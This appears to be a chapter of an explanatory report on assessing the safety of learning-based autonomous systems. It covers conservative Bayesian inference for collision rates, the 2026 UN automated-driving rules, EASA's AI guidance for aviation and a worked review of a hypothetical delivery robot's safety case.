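People who write a safety case can also assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An independent assessor who looks for defeaters helps protect against this, provided they can delay approval.

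### Conservative Bayesian inference

A tree shows which evidence supports which claim, but it does not combine the results of component tests and trips into one number. Bayesian inference can combine them. It starts with a prior, the probabilities that an assessor gives to different collision rates before the trips, and updates those probabilities with the results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

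Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that a robot collides on at most 1 trip in 10,000. Of all the complete priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) sets out the approach, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars.

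Let θ be the prior confidence that the collision rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit that the owner wants, with p larger than ε. After n independent trips without a collision, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst prior is the one that leaves the assessor least confident. It puts all of the probability θ at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the robot breaks the limit but is most likely to complete the trips without a collision.

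For the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000 and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Collision-free trips for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Days of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 29 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 16 |
| 80% | 1,731 | 9 |
| 90% | 830 | 4 |

The zero-failure formula requires 2,995 trips, so a weak prior makes the test longer. In that formula, 95% confidence describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, while in the method with a prior it is the assessor's degree of belief about this robot. The owner's contract should state which meaning it uses.

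The limit in the prior, ε, must also be stricter than the limit in the claim, p. If the two are equal, the powers cancel and the result is θ no matter how many trips the robot completes, because the trips cannot distinguish a robot exactly at the limit from one barely above it.

Using what engineers know before road testing could greatly reduce the number of test miles driverless cars need. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles was calculated without that knowledge. If engineers start with 90% confidence that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, about 76 million miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate.

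A single collision changes the result drastically. The worst prior could then put θ at a collision rate of zero, which the collision disproves, leaving no confidence. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a second belief, that the rate cannot be below a certain floor. Suppose the floor is 1 collision in 100,000 trips and the prior confidence is 80%. With one collision in 1,731 trips, confidence in the owner's limit is 18% instead of 95%, and regaining 95% takes about 6,200 trips in total.

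### Where the prior comes from

Critics object that nobody can justify the prior, and in the example the result depends heavily on it. After 830 collision-free trips, an assessor who started at 90% confidence is 95% confident, but one who started at 50% is only 68% confident. Settling their disagreement would take many more trips. By the zero-failure formula, even 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 16,100 collision-free trips, far more than the prior saves.

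The prior therefore has to come from other kinds of evidence. For example, the manufacturer might prove that the robot stops within its bumper's travel at low speed, or show that similar robots have a long record in other buildings. Component tests can contribute only if their results can be converted into a rate per trip, and average error rates per frame or decision cannot. Trips that helped form the prior cannot count again as new evidence.

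Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that such indirect evidence cannot justify confidence in extremely low failure rates. This is a strong argument against using a prior to support a claim of one serious injury in a million trips. The argument is weaker for a claim of 1 in 1,000, which the owner can check by waiting a few more days. A reasonable compromise is to fix the prior before the trips, give the result for several priors, and accept the claim early only if the result supports it even under a sceptical prior.

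The method also assumes that the robot does not change during the trips. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended it in 2020 to cover a new version of the robot that the assessor believes is better than the old one, but the assessor must again justify the strength of that belief.

### The United Nations rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It held two votes because two international agreements with different members cover vehicle rules. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Parties to this agreement recognise each other's approvals. Thirteen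 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

The rules were not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes binding after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one fifth of the parties object. A June report by the news agency WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), gave roughly one month, which does not fit this procedure. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country still has to start its own national process under the 1998 agreement.

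According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A national approval authority reviews the case under the 1958 agreement. Under the 1998 agreement, a designated assessor may do so instead.

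Crash comparisons like Waymo's cannot show that a car matches a careful driver, because their benchmark is the current mix of drivers. To show this, a manufacturer needs a model of what a careful driver would have done in each situation, and the assessor has to judge that model too.

The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks over the driving system's whole life. It has to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. Simulation covers many rare situations, track tests check the simulator on a few of them, and road tests can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. If a car on the track brakes later than the simulator predicted, the assessor should trust the simulated results less.

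Simulators have to meet credibility criteria. Earlier UN guidelines on validating automated driving, known as the New Assessment/Test Method, list five properties to examine:

- capability: what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it;
- accuracy: how closely it reproduces real data;
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- usability: the training and experience its users need;
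- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the operating conditions and the system under test.

The pairs of real and simulated trips in the delivery example test only the simulator's accuracy, not its capability. A simulator could reproduce all 200 trips and still be unable to represent a wet floor.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor performance and report critical occurrences, and the vehicle must record data relevant to safety. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that contains reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations.

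The safety management system covers the whole life of the driving system, so it has to deal with software changes. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, already requires manufacturers to assess before each update whether it affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. The regulation contains no statistical test for updates, so the manufacturer has to justify how many miles the new version needs.

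The new rules also leave the tolerated failure rate to the safety case. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Neither account mentions a permitted rate of missed objects, wrong decisions, failed trips or harmful updates.

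This approach avoids a fixed list of tests, which would invite manufacturers to train their cars for those tests and could not cover cars with very different designs and operating conditions. But two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient verdict would count in other countries too. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

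### European guidance for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and says it should maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to follow.

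In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects an applicant to declare the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and link the test results to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification.

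EASA's published guidance offers little to a manufacturer whose system learns in operation. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models frozen from the time of approval and excludes those that keep learning in use. The 2026 conference paper calls for configuration control and detection of data drift and declining performance after deployment, but it describes no route to approval for a model that changes itself in flight, so an applicant would be wise to plan for frozen versions.

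A later draft of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human user present. The guidance on reinforcement learning does not by itself permit a system to learn in operation, because a developer can finish this kind of training before approval.

EASA's conference paper requires performance at an "appropriate level" without giving a figure, but aviation has numerical targets for whole functions. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft constantly in the air. Aviation authorities therefore rely on redundancy, analysis and strict control of how the manufacturer develops its software,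 rather than on operating tests to show such a rate.

Neither the UN rules nor EASA's guidance, as these documents describe them, sets a number for each of the four levels. The manufacturer has to propose the limits, and the assessor has to judge whether they fit together.

### Reviewing the delivery robot's evidence

No vehicle regulator will review the delivery robot, because the UN rules apply to road vehicles. Suppose the owner hires an independent assessor, and the manufacturer submits this hypothetical file, in which each claim has 95% confidence.

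| Level | Claim | Evidence | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The detector misses a person within three metres in at most 1 frame in 200 | 120 misses in 60,000 labelled frames, or 1 in 500 | The misses form six runs of 20 frames | Rejected as support for the collision limit, because the unit is wrong |
| Action selection | Given a correct list, at most 1 decision in 10,000 commands an unsafe speed | No failure in 40,000 replayed lists | The lists come from trips with an older policy | Accepted if a repeat with current lists succeeds |
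| Whole episodes | At most 1 trip in 1,000 ends in a collision | 3,100 trips without a collision | Only 1,400 trips used the current version | Not yet shown |
| Runtime adaptation | At most 1 nightly update in 100 releases a model that exceeds the collision limit | All 30 updates in a pilot passed the release test, and successful deliveries rose from 92% to 95% | The release test is only 200 trips | Rejected |

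The perception result implies a failure rate about sixty times what the safety case allows, although it looks like the strongest result in the file. The 60,000 frames come from 600 encounters, and 1% of those encounters contain a run of 20 missed frames, which is long enough for the robot to hit the person. With three encounters per trip, about 3% of trips would contain such a run, while the safety case allows 1 in 2,000 for perception. The claim about the rate of missed frames is still probably true, because the upper bound is about 1 miss in 250 frames even if the assessor treats each run of misses as one event.

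This finding also changes the meaning of the trip record. If 3% of trips contain a long miss, about 93 of the 3,100 trips had one, yet none ended in a collision. Most likely, people saw the robot and stepped aside. If so, the safety case depends on the unstated assumption that people will keep watching out for the robot. Staff who have grown used to it may pay less attention, and a blind visitor may not notice it at all. The manufacturer can test the robot without this help by placing a padded dummy in its path.

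For action selection, 40,000 decisions without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 13,000, which meets the claim if the decisions are independent. The manufacturer can close the gap without more driving by taking lists from the current version's recordings. The result still doesn't cover lists with missing people, which are this robot's main weakness.

The current version's 1,400 whole trips give an upper bound on its collision rate of about 1 in 470. Suppose the manufacturer proposes to use conservative Bayesian inference to make up for the missing trips. The formula gives 95% confidence after 1,400 trips only if the assessor was already 84% confident in a collision rate of 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer cites the component tests to justify that prior confidence, but the perception test weakens the case for it. The assessor rejects the prior and requires the full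 2,995 trips.

The release test for nightly updates is far too short. A model that collides on 1 trip in 500, twice the permitted rate, has a 67% chance of completing 200 trips without a collision. Even if later testing had shown all 30 releases to be harmless, the upper bound on harmful releases would be 9.5%, above the permitted 1%. The better delivery rate doesn't measure collisions, so it doesn't help.

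The order of the repairs matters because improving the detector after driving the missing 1,595 trips would void the trip record. The assessor therefore tells the manufacturer to switch off nightly updates, fix the long misses, repeat the encounter and dummy tests, and only then freeze the software and start counting trips from zero. Fixed cameras should record contacts that the bumper switch ignores. A supervisor may stop the robot remotely during these 15 days, but each stop counts as a collision unless the recording shows that the robot was already braking in time.
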